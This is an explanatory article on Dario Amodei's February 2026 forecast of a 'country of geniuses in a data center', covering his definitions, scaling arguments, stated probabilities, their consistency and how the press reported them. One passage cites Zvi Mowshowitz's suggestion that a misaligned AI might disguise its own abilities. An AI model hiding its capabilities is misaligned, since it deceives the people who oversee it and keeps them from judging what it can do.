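# Dario Amodei's February 2026 forecast of a "country of geniuses in a data center"

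## The interview and what "the end of the exponential" means

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel when he expected a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. He had a hunch, at about even odds, that this would exist within one to three years, and he was at least 90% sure that it would within ten. Patel published the 142-minute interview on 13 February under the title *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

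Amodei has a background in biology and was a vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he left at the end of 2020 with the people who became Anthropic's other founders, including his sister Daniela Amodei, now the company's president. They thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At the time of the interview, Amodei was running a company of 2,500 people, which he told Patel left him little room for research insight of his own. He said that if he could see things others could not, it was mostly because he saw what went on inside Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check much of what he sees there.

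Patel had interviewed Amodei once before, about three years earlier. The second conversation covered training methods, the economy, Anthropic's spending, regulation and China. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, complained that the interview played down catastrophic risk and contained almost nothing on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. That is a little harsh, since they did discuss misaligned AIs and the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude, but they spent most of the time on how fast AI would advance and who would profit.

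The interview came out eighteen days after Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which sets out the dangers he expects from AI at this level. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay sincere but also called it a "novella-length marketing message", because its remedies suit a company that sells itself on safety. On 12 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. According to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*, the only larger round by a private company was OpenAI's $40 billion in March 2025. Anthropic gave its annualized revenue (current monthly revenue times twelve) as $14 billion. A valuation of 27 times revenue makes sense only if the models keep improving and selling, so the forecast was in the company's interest. The forecast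 may still be right, but Amodei's confidence alone should not count for much as evidence.

### How developers make a large language model

Claude is a large language model, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model predicts each next token in the text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next tokens a little more probable.

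A model cannot guess the next word well across arithmetic, legal argument, computer programs and many other kinds of text without picking up some of the abilities that went into writing them. Amodei gave Patel an example from his years at OpenAI, where he worked on an early model called GPT-2. A user could type in a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, and the model would continue the pattern, in effect fitting a line through the data. It did this poorly, but nobody had trained it for the task.

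Reinforcement learning comes after pre-training. The model attempts a task, such as solving a math competition problem or fixing a bug in a program. An automatic checker scores the attempt if the task has a checkable answer; otherwise, the score can come from human ratings. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. Amodei said that developers began with math contests, moved on to code and were now adding many other kinds of task. As in pre-training, the hope is that practice on a broad enough range of tasks will carry over to tasks the model never practiced.

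The second stage matters a lot for the forecast because pre-training alone produces a program that continues text, and the milestone is an AI that does jobs. Amodei writes in his essay that pre-training on human writing gives a model a wide range of humanlike "personas", and that researchers believe the later training mostly selects among these while also teaching the model how to do its tasks.

Both stages use compute, which means processing power: large numbers of specialized chips running in data centers. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Every use of the finished model takes compute as well, so a company has to divide its chips between training the next model and serving customers with the present one. People in the industry often measure data centers by the electricity they draw. Amodei reckoned that AI companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, and that the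 amount was going up roughly threefold each year. (A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt.)

### What it means for a capability to grow exponentially

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. The News International's *Why is Anthropic's own CEO calling for a pause?* (2026) reports that Amodei explained the idea on American television in September 2026 with the doubling series one, two, four, eight, sixteen, thirty-two. In a series like this, more than half of the total increase comes in the last step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology doubles every year and will reach the human level after ten years. After seven years it is only three years from the goal, but it stands at one eighth of the human level, so anyone who judges by the progress so far will think the goal is a long way off.

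The word "exponential" is exact for compute or revenue but looser for ability, which has no natural unit that could double. Amodei told Patel that a model's results on math contests are "log-linear" in the length of training, meaning that they rise with its logarithm. If a score S depends on compute C in this way, then S = a + b log C, where a and b are constants. If compute starts at C₀ and triples every year, then after t years C = C₀ × 3^t, and the score is S = a + b log C₀ + (b log 3)t. The last term grows by the same amount each year, so on a test of this kind, exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in the score.

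Amodei also describes the models themselves as improving in steady steps. He told Patel that they had moved from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work. In coding they had gone beyond that. He said the pace had matched his expectations to within a year or two, although he had not foreseen that coding in particular would advance faster. School levels are a rough measure because models have gaps at every level, whereas a person with a doctorate can nearly always do what a high school student can. Amodei said that models could not yet operate an ordinary computer screen reliably enough for many jobs.

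Dario Amodei also uses "exponential" for two curves. One is the capability of the models, which is what "the end of the exponential" refers to. The other is diffusion, the spread of the technology through companies and the economy, which he expects to be fast as well but to trail capability. In The Decoder's article "The exponential continues until it doesn't", Daniela Amodei attributes the saying in the title to her colleagues at Anthropic and adds that nobody there can guarantee that the exponential will continue.

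### What "end" means

Strictly speaking, an exponential curve has no end, and some readers took the phrase as an admission that growth was about to flatten. The newsletter RDCO (2026), in notes with the same title as the interview, found this remarkable coming from the head of a company whose valuation depends on continued scaling. The reading is natural because real growth often follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the standard example of an epidemic, in which cases multiply while nearly everyone can still be infected, then level off as the disease runs out of people to infect.

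Amodei used "end" to mean the stretch of the curve where models reach and pass the best humans. Later in the interview, while discussing China, he told Patel that "the exponential will continue" and that models would get smarter even after they amounted to a country of geniuses, but he thought the practical value of further gains might shrink. Once AI has solved human biology, he suggested, harder and more obscure math problems may remain, but they will matter less. SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* reads him the same way and describes an endgame in which AI systems max out every test pegged to human ability.

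That description also helps explain the confusion. On a test with a top mark of 100%, models' scores must level off as they approach it, whatever happens to their underlying ability. A graph of those scores will look just like the S-curve of a technology that is nearing its limits.

Amodei did expect some things to slow down. He guessed that growth in Anthropic's revenue, which had been increasing about tenfold a year, would slow somewhat during 2026. He also expected spending on each new model to stop multiplying eventually. Compute was growing threefold a year, while he thought the economy might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year even with powerful AI, and at some point, he said, "you run out of money in the economy". This is somewhat hard to reconcile with endless improvement. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, they will stop rising when compute does, unless progress comes from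 somewhere else. Amodei said better algorithms would still arrive, but he did not say how fast models would improve on that basis. Those who expect a slowdown may therefore be right about the long run, though they have misread what he said was near.

Patel also doubted that passing the human range would be a distinct event. He felt that their earlier interview had aged badly because his questions assumed a decisive moment two or three years ahead. Since then, AI had improved and more people used it, but no such moment had come. Amodei agreed that the curve is smooth, but said it can still have "distinguished points", such as a level of skill at which one country's AI can break into any computer system that lacks an equally good defense. Companies and countries would reach such points at different times, and whoever got there first would have an advantage for a while. He also made clear that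 the country of geniuses did not yet exist in February 2026, saying that everyone in Washington would know if it did.

### His complaint about the public

Early in the interview, Patel asked what had surprised Amodei most in the previous three years. Amodei answered that it was "the lack of public recognition of how close we are". He found it "absolutely wild" that people, including people in the AI world, were still arguing about the same old political issues. He had aimed the same complaint at American policymakers in his essay, which he had described as an attempt to "jolt people awake".

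He gives this as his reason for speaking out. Legislatures are slow, and he thought that evidence of serious danger, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, might appear as soon as later that year. He wanted lawmakers, economists and national security officials to be ready to act faster than they normally would, and he said he was sending them a "message of urgency". Towards the end, Patel asked what a future historian of the period would be most likely to miss. Amodei's first answer was how little the outside world had understood at each stage. He said the average person on the street "has no idea", even if the milestone was only a year or two away.

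Amodei cited no polling for any of this, and inattention is not the only possible explanation. Most people judge a technology by what it changes around them, and by Amodei's account those changes come some time after the capability does. Someone who sees few changes at work may be drawing a fair conclusion from what they can see. Amodei himself admitted in a television interview in September 2026, seven months after he spoke to Patel, that he had not fully grasped what exponential growth would be like once it arrived, The News International reported. By then he was calling this growth a "warning sign", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign that we need to slow down"* (2026).

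## What a "country of geniuses in a data center" would be

In his October 2024 essay about the good AI could do, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei listed six properties of the AI he had in mind and summed them up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the list almost word for word in his January 2026 essay, so he was still using the same definition when he spoke to Patel a few weeks later.

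The list describes what he calls "powerful AI". Most people in the industry would call it AGI, for artificial general intelligence, but they use that term for anything from a program that can do ordinary office work to one that outdoes every human. Amodei finds the term imprecise and thinks it has picked up too much hype and science fiction. He also dislikes it when AI leaders talk about the world after AGI like prophets leading their people to salvation. The AI Now Institute makes the same complaint about his own phrase, which *The AGI Mythology* treats as an example of the "sublime imagery" that AI firms use. In the interview, Amodei used "powerful AI", "AGI" and "country of geniuses in a data center" for much the same thing.

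### The six properties

The AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Amodei names biology, programming, math, engineering and writing, but does not say how many fields make "most". There is no Nobel Prize for programming, math or engineering, so the prize is shorthand for the top of a field. He expects the AI to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. Some of this is easy to check, because a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language and run tests on software. But critics will not agree on a score for a novel, and a new idea in biology may need years of experiments. In a note, Amodei defines intelligence as general problem-solving ability, which includes reasoning, planning, creativity and learning. Patel thinks current models lack the ability to learn.

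The AI must also have everything that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people. Giving a model these interfaces is fairly simple, but Amodei wants it to use them with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. Researchers measure this kind of skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, such as OSWorld's jobs on an ordinary desktop computer. In the interview, Amodei recalled that models' OSWorld scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter. He called benchmarks imperfect, but these scores help to explain why he thought models were not yet reliable enough for many jobs, since someone has to find and redo the third of the tasks that a model fails.

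People can give the AI a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it will do it on its own as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to. It is not clear whether these times are the AI's or a human's. For an AI that works at ten times human speed, a week is ten weeks of a person's work, and at a hundred times it is nearly two years. Researchers usually count in human time. The research organization METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled human. Amodei cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, has a time horizon of about four hours at 50% reliability. Time horizon is a good measure of this ability, at least for software, but Amodei's definition does not include a success rate, and few employers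 would accept 50% on week-long assignments.

The AI must be able to control existing tools, robots or laboratory equipment through a computer, but it does not need a body. Anyone with access to a machine can check whether an AI can run it. In many laboratories, though, people still do most of the handling, and the AI would have no equipment to control for that work. Amodei suggests that it could tell humans which experiments to run, as a professor does with graduate students. He does not count a revolution in robotics as part of the milestone, and he told Patel that such a revolution might take another year or two.

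The last two properties make this a "country" rather than a single genius. The chips used for training can run millions of copies of the model, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained for particular jobs. Separate work is easy to confirm, since AI companies already run many copies of a model for different customers. Collaboration is harder to judge. A fair test would be to give a thousand copies and a human team the same project, one too big for a single person, such as designing a new chip, and compare the results. The copies share blind spots as well as knowledge, so a thousand of them checking each other's work might all miss an error that an outsider would notice.

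### How large the country would be

If a developer runs N copies of a model and each works s times as fast as a person, together they do the work of N × s people. One million copies at ten times human speed do the work of 10 million people, about the population of Sweden. At a hundred times human speed, they do the work of 100 million.

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine a country of, say, 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He counts their speed separately, saying that this country can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. On that reading, they do the work of 500 million people working at normal speed. If the 50 million included the speed advantage, there would be only five million AI copies. In the same sentence, he says that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster" than humans. At 200 times, 50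 million copies would do the work of 10 billion people, more than the world's population.

| Copies | Speed relative to a human | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 times | 10 million |
| 1 million | 100 times | 100 million |
| 5 million | 10 times | 50 million |
| 50 million | 10 times | 500 million |
| 50 million | 100 times | 5 billion |

Every row is compatible with something Amodei wrote, and the largest country is 500 times the size of the smallest. Measured in full-time human workers, each total would be about four times larger, because an AI could work all 168 hours in a week and a full-time employee works about 40. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, reported on the essay under a headline that described every AI cluster as having the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. The headline turned a number Amodei had picked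 for a thought experiment into a prediction, though he used only the word "millions" in his definition.

The range of 10 to 100 times comes from how fast models handled text in 2024. Amodei says they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. A person might take two minutes to read a 500-word page and twelve minutes to type it, so the models were about 60 times faster at reading and 36 times faster at writing. But work involves more than reading and typing, and a model that writes several pages of reasoning before each step loses some of its speed advantage. Amodei adds that larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and that these effects had roughly canceled out so far.

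Extra speed is also different from extra workers. If a project has ten steps and each depends on the one before, hiring ten times as many people will not finish it ten times sooner. Someone who thinks ten times as fast could do that if every step consisted only of thinking, but many projects also involve waiting for cells to grow or for a supplier to deliver. If thinking takes a fraction f of the project's time and an AI does it s times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s). When half the time is thinking, an AI at ten times human speed makes the project about 1.8 times as fast, and one at a hundred times human speed makes it slightly less than twice as fast. Amodei allows for this in his definition, where he says that the physical world or the software the AI uses may limit its speed.

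Outsiders would find it hard to estimate the number of copies because companies rarely publish how much compute each one needs, but electricity gives a rough guide. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. That much power would give one million copies 5,000 watts each, or 50 million copies 100 watts each. A hundred watts is about what a human body uses and much less than one of the best AI chips draws, so each chip would have to run ten or more of the 50 million copies at once. This is plausible, since chips already serve many users at the same time, but there could be far fewer copies if each has to reason at length about every step.

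### The shorter definition of March 2025

Anthropic also gave the White House office a definition of powerful AI with four properties instead of six. The AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control physical equipment through digital connections. The company left out the number of copies, their speed and their ability to work together.

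It also lowered the standard for the properties it kept. It replaced "smarter than" a Nobel Prize winner with "matching or exceeding" one, dropped writing from the list of fields, and no longer required the AI to use a computer better than the most capable humans. The submission still likens powerful AI to a country of geniuses, but a single copy working at human speed would have all four properties. Anthropic dropped the comparison from the summary on its website.

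In the interview, Patel read out a version of this wording, shortened further by leaving out the property about working for days or weeks. Amodei replied that the description came from *Machines of Loving Grace*. The idea does come from that essay, but the weaker wording is from Anthropic's submission.

The missing numbers may not matter much, because a company with enough chips to train such a model could probably run a great many copies of it. The lower standard of skill matters more, because an AI may equal the best biologists well before it surpasses them. The forecast could then come true under the March 2025 wording but not the original.

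### The video editor and "we would know it"

Patel wanted a more concrete example, so he chose the work of his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. He asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked for him for six months. Amodei said the country of geniuses would be able to do this job. It would control a computer screen, watch Patel's earlier interviews, read reactions to them on Twitter, study the history of his edits, and ask him and his staff questions.

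This is a better test than most on the list. Patel could run it on real episodes without knowing who had edited which, and it covers judgment and familiarity with an employer, which benchmarks mostly miss. It also requires something other than genius, because an AI that can prove theorems might still cut out the best ten minutes of an interview. Patel said that when he asked models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and that he could not help them improve as he would an employee.

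Mowshowitz bets that Claude Opus 4.6, which was available in February 2026, could already do most of an editor's tasks if someone spent six months coaching it and keeping notes on Patel's preferences. He concedes that it would need continual supervision. This falls short of the test, because an employer who has to keep supervising the AI will still prefer the human.

The other test is Amodei's remark that "we would know it" if the country of geniuses existed, as would everyone in Washington, though people in rural areas might not. He was answering Patel, who had mentioned people who think AGI is basically here and only slow adoption hides it. The remark is a useful check on exaggeration, including by Amodei's own company, because by this test the milestone has not been reached if experts are still arguing about whether it has.

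But a country of geniuses could exist without outsiders noticing. Mowshowitz suggests that an AI company might keep the geniuses for itself and hide them, or that the AI might be capable and misaligned enough to disguise its own abilities. In the first case, Amodei's "we" would include the company's staff but perhaps not the US government.

### The milestone and its effects

Amodei called the arrival of the country of geniuses "the starting gun". Curing a disease would still require making the biological discovery, manufacturing the drug and getting it through the regulatory process. He pointed out that it took a year and a half to get COVID vaccines to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote parts of Africa decades after the first vaccine.

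He makes the same separation in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where powerful AI starts a "5-10 year clock". By its end, if all goes well, he thinks AI could have helped defeat most diseases. Amodei expects the geniuses to run into limits that intelligence alone cannot remove quickly: experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and people are bound by laws and habits. He compares this to hiring more pilots for an air force that is out of planes, which does not help much. He thinks the AI would gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments.

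Cancer deaths in 2030 would therefore not be evidence against the forecast. This makes the forecast harder to refute, and it fits poorly with the claim that "we would know it" if the effects take years. Presumably everyone in Washington would notice work that needs no laboratory or regulator, such as software, mathematics and AI research, along with the ability to break into computer systems.

Patel suspected that he and Amodei had "different definitions" in mind. Amodei had explained that Anthropic could not risk committing to $5 trillion of compute, or $1 trillion a year for five years. Patel said that he would happily spend $5 trillion to run an actual country of human geniuses, who could start their own companies or work on improving AI if drug companies did not want to hire them. Amodei answered that a company that bought so much compute would go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived even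 a year late. He did not address the point about definitions.

The written definition is close to what Patel described, so Amodei and Patel probably disagree more about what the geniuses would be worth in their first years. Amodei mostly spoke of them as a service to sell, and he said even they would not be an "infinitely compelling product", because large companies take time to adopt anything. Patel was thinking of a workforce its owner could use immediately. Mowshowitz sides with Patel and thinks Amodei predicts far too little impact for the abilities he forecasts. The limits on intelligence that Amodei describes explain why cures would be slow, but they do much less to explain why millions of geniuses would struggle to earn money from software, which they could write and sell without waiting for a clinical trial.

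### Is the definition too vague to test?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, made this objection three months before the interview. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he credits Anthropic with making a prediction at all but says its descriptions leave key aspects of powerful AI unclear. He could not tell whether the term covers a range of abilities, or where in that range the published description falls. If it describes a typical powerful AI, for instance, a somewhat weaker one might also count.

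He therefore worked out what an AI that fits the description ought to be able to automate, and proposed three criteria:

- Nearly all AI research and development, with progress at least about as fast as human researchers would make.
- Nearly all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to take over perhaps a quarter or more of that work in the United States.

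Greenblatt would call Anthropic's prediction clearly false if AIs plainly could do none of these by the start of July 2027. He thinks the first will be the easiest to settle, at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait if a company doesn't release its best models.

The objection is valid for the phrase "country of geniuses", which could mean almost anything, but less so for the six properties. An AI that cannot reliably operate a computer, or that loses track of its task after a day's work, does not meet the definition, however good it is at mathematics. If an AI passed the video-editor test in many different jobs while millions of copies did original research, it would be hard to deny that it met the definition. Cases between these two are unclear because Amodei never says how reliable the AI must be or how many fields it may fail in. Models tend to improve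 unevenly, so informed people may well disagree for a time, perhaps a year or more, about whether the country exists.

Greenblatt's criteria would shorten that period, since it is easier to see whether an AI can run a research department than whether it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. But the criteria are his reading of the definition, and Amodei did not adopt them in the interview. The July 2027 deadline also applies only to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast, and Amodei gave Patel a wider range of dates.

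## The dates and probabilities he gave

Amodei predicted several times in the interview when the country of geniuses would arrive, and he sounded surer at some times than at others. He also gave dates for progress in coding, revenue and other areas. The table quotes these claims from the published transcript.

| What he was dating | When | How he put it |
|---|---|---|
| Country of geniuses | Within ten years | 90%; later "99%, 95%" |
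| Country of geniuses | By 2035 | "crazy" to say it won't happen |
| Country of geniuses | One to two years, "maybe more like one to three" | A hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing" |
| Country of geniuses | Within "a few years" | "Very high conviction" |
| Country of geniuses | Within a year or two | "A hunch"; also "I really do believe that we could" |
| Country of geniuses | 2026, "maybe 2027" | "My hunch", possibly off by a year or two |
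| End-to-end software engineering | One or two years | "I think we'll be there", barring shocks; later only "may" |
| End-to-end software engineering | Ten years | "No way we will not be there" |
| Continual learning (lasting improvement on the job) | The next year or two | "A good chance" |
| Trillions of dollars in AI revenue | Before 2030 | "Hard for me to see" that it won't happen |
| Trillions in revenue, counted from the country of geniuses | One or two years later | Could stretch to five, but he is skeptical |
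| A revolution in robotics | A year or two after the country of geniuses | "Maybe" |
| Compute the industry builds | 100 gigawatts in 2028, 300 in 2029 | "Might", with the math done in his head |
| Anthropic making a profit | 2028, possibly 2026 | "Really uncertain" |
| Slower growth in Anthropic's revenue | During 2026 | A guess |
| Firmer evidence of danger, such as AI-aided bioterrorism | Later in 2026 | "Might" |

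Most of these periods start from the date of the conversation. Amodei talked about January's revenue, so he and Patel probably recorded the conversation at most a few weeks before it came out in February. One year therefore means February 2027, three years February 2029 and ten years February 2036. "By 2035" is a little earlier than ten years, but Amodei was repeating a date Patel had just used and probably did not mean it as a separate deadline.

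He gave the 50/50 hunch only when Patel pressed him for a date on the AI video editor. He prefaced it with "if you made me guess" and said it was "really hard to tell". He did explain the 90% figure.

### Why 90% and not more

Amodei said that when he first saw scaling work, in 2019, he gave the idea about a 50% chance. He now puts the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He thinks it is hard to go much higher for any forecast of this kind because the world is so unpredictable, and he puts the ceiling at perhaps 95%. The last 5% covers shocks that would delay everything by ten years, such as internal turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips.

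He gives another 5% to the chance that AI fails at tasks whose results nobody can check reliably, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method. He is "almost certain" that AI will learn to do these tasks too. If it doesn't, he still expects it to do all the verifiable tasks and some of the others, so about half of his 10% chance of failure is a world in which AI has taken over programming. Since the definition asks only for "most relevant fields", some people might say that the country of geniuses had arrived even then.

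The two risks add up to 10%, which leaves about a 90% chance of avoiding both. If they are independent, that chance is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.

The later "99%, 95%" does not fit this breakdown, because 99% is above the ceiling he had set half an hour earlier and 95% makes no allowance for the unverifiable tasks. An unedited machine transcript from the transcription service Cockatoo has the same two numbers in the same order, so Patel's editing did not cause the mismatch. Amodei may have said 99% and then corrected himself to 95%. The fairest figure to hold him to is 90%, since it is the one he gave reasons for.

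Both 5% figures are round numbers that he did not derive from data. He called the unverifiable tasks his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", so he gave almost no weight to other technical obstacles, such as models ceasing to improve as developers add compute. Someone who added a 20% chance of that to his two risks would estimate about 70% instead of 90%. A deliberate pause would presumably count as a shock, but he did not mention one here.

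### Whether the numbers agree

A simple model shows whether his short-range and long-range odds fit together. Suppose that in every year the country of geniuses has the same chance of arriving, if it has not arrived already. Let q be the chance of getting through a year without it. The chance of getting through t years without it is then qᵗ. Even odds at three years mean that q³ = 1/2, so q is about 0.79 and the chance of arrival is about 21% in each year. The chance that it has arrived after t years is

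P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/3)

If the hunch means even odds at two years, a 2 replaces the 3.

| Years from the interview | Date | Even odds at three years | Even odds at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2027 | 21% | 29% |
| 2 | February 2028 | 37% | 50% |
| 3 | February 2029 | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | February 2031 | 69% | 82% |
| 10 | February 2036 | 90% | 97% |

The 50/50 hunch is therefore almost exactly consistent with the 90% figure for ten years if the hunch refers to three years. If it refers to two years, the ten-year figure is 97%, which is between the 99% and the 95%. Amodei probably didn't do this calculation, but his intuitions about the near and distant future are at least compatible.

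His "very high conviction" of "a few years" is harder to reconcile with his other estimates. If a few years means five, the three-year version gives a 69% chance of arrival by then, and few people would describe a 31% chance of being wrong as very high conviction. If he meant 90% by five years, a constant rate would give a 75% chance by three years, well above his 50/50, and a 99% chance by ten years.

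All three statements can be true if the country of geniuses is especially likely to arrive in the fourth and fifth years. To get from 50% at three years to 90% at five, the yearly chance would have to jump from about 21% to about 55%. It would then have to fall to zero, because he also gives only 90% at ten years. That drop is fairly reasonable, since the remaining 10% consists of scenarios with a ten-year delay or a lasting obstacle. It also fits his remarks that he might be off by a year or two but not by much. But together the three statements make a much bolder forecast than the hunch alone. If the country of geniuses had not arrived by February 2029, anyone who accepted the forecast would have to believe there was an 80% chance of it arriving in the next two years.

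The revenue forecast is hard to reconcile with the hunch if trillions of dollars have to wait until a year after the country of geniuses arrives. It would then have to arrive by the end of 2028 for the money to come before 2030. The chance of that is 49% under the three-year version of the hunch, which is too low if Amodei finds it hard to imagine the money not coming by then. The forecasts could still be consistent, because he also told Patel that present methods were enough to generate trillions even if they left gaps in the country of geniuses.

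The model is only an illustration, and its main assumption, a constant rate of arrival, is doubtful. Under that assumption, progress made in 2026 does not make arrival in 2027 more likely. Amodei believes that AI models improve steadily, which suggests that the chance of arrival in a given year starts low and rises. But the chance might fall in later years if compute growth slows. The model also treats arrival as a single event with a clear date, and it may not be one.

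### How to score the forecast

By 5 December 2026, a little under ten months had passed since the interview. The chance of arrival by then is 17% under the three-year version and 24% under the two-year version. On Amodei's own odds, the country of geniuses would probably not exist yet, so its absence is very weak evidence about whether he is right.

Because the model assumes a constant rate, a year without the country of geniuses leaves the outlook unchanged. Someone who in February gave even odds of its arrival within three years could give the same odds in December for the next three years. Updating a forecast is reasonable, but a forecast can never fail if its window restarts with every update. In June 2026, Amodei (2026) still wrote of "a year or two longer" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but by then as a condition, saying that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for that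 long. Anyone scoring the February forecast should therefore use the dates he gave in February.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Amodei's 50% hunch will score 0.25 in February 2029 whatever happens. His 90% forecast will score 0.01 if the country of geniuses exists by February 2036 and 0.81 if it does not.

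Comparing Amodei with other forecasters is more informative, because a miss counts against him only if they thought a miss was more likely than he did. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026) reported that Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an "intelligence explosion" that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. The comparison is rough because Amodei's milestone does not require an explosion. Carrying his three-year hunch forward from late November, assuming the milestone had not been reached by then, gives about 38% by the end of 2028, between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates.

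The chance that the country of geniuses will not exist by then is 80% on Erdil's number and 62% on Amodei's. Its absence would therefore favor Erdil's forecast by a factor of only 1.3, while its arrival would favor Amodei's by a factor of nearly two. Either result would be weak evidence for one forecast over the other, as would a miss in February 2029, the hunch's deadline.

A miss in February 2036 would be far more serious. Amodei gives it a probability of 10%, while a more cautious forecaster might have given it 50%, so the miss would favor that forecaster by five to one. It would count less against Amodei if a war had destroyed the chip factories, since he named that risk in advance, but his 90% already includes that risk and should not be adjusted for it again.

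Some of his other claims have dates but no probabilities. Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised this problem in November 2025 about Anthropic's forecast for late 2026 or early 2027. "We expect" suggested to him a probability above 50%, while "could" suggested only a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. Amodei put his own hunch at 50/50, but his "a good chance" of continual learning by February 2028 might mean 40% or 80%. He was more definite about end-to-end software engineering, which he said he expected by the same date. If AI cannot do the whole job by then and no great shock has intervened, he will have been wrong, and this will be known long before anyone can judge his 90% forecast.

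### How others reported it

Many people saw the forecast in a shorter form. In the Fortune article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, Ma (2026) wrote that Amodei was confident the milestone was "achievable soon" and quoted him as believing that it could come "in one to two years". Ma did not mention the 50/50 or the 90%. The quotation is accurate, and Amodei himself left the odds out of that sentence, but he had given them a couple of minutes earlier and had just called the same dates a hunch. A reader of the article would still think he had been wrong if the milestone had not arrived by February 2028, even though he had given that date even odds at most.

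*Dario Amodei Says AGI Is 1-3 Years Away. Here's His Full Breakdown*, from the investor newsletter The VC Corner, says that he "doesn't hedge anymore". It reports the 90% but not the 50/50, and it ends by assigning one to three years to verifiable tasks and ten years to everything else. That split misreads the forecast, because his hunch of one to three years was for the whole country of geniuses, and ten years was the period in which he was nearly sure of it.

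Blockchain.News' *Anthropic CEO Predicts AI Could Reach Genius-Level Intelligence in 1-3 Years* (2026) kept the 50% in its text but changed "99%, 95%" to 99.95%, apparently by running the two numbers together. A 95% forecast implies a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, which the change reduced to 1 in 2,000.

Reporters had also made Amodei's January essay sound more certain than it was. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", but also that it could be "considerably further out". Kahn reported in Fortune that Amodei had written that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to him a "strong belief" that it would come within a year or two, though it also quoted his warning that continued progress was "not certain". Reporters were not solely to blame for the overstatement, because the essay itself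 is hard to reconcile on this point. Early on, Amodei said that nothing in it was meant "to communicate certainty or even likelihood", but he later argued that there was a "strong chance" of powerful AI arriving very soon.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the interview claim by claim, took Amodei to expect the geniuses within a few years and possibly in 2026, which matches "2026, maybe 2027". On the 90% figure, he told readers to "notice the goalposts", because people in AI now treat ten years to human-level AI as a long time. That is a fair point about the debate with Patel, where the skeptical position was humanlike AI by 2035. Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Amodei about the unverifiable tasks. He expects skills that models learn on checkable tasks to carry over, though less strongly, and thinks many hard tasks have checkable parts.

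Mowshowitz also wrote that Amodei was "very confident" the geniuses would arrive by 2028, which he called overconfident, and that Amodei sounded surer than Anthropic's spending implied. But Amodei mentioned 2028 in a slow scenario for revenue and gave no odds for that year. His hunch implies that the geniuses are about as likely as not to arrive by the end of 2028. The charge of overconfidence fits "very high conviction" much better.

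## The argument that more compute keeps producing better models

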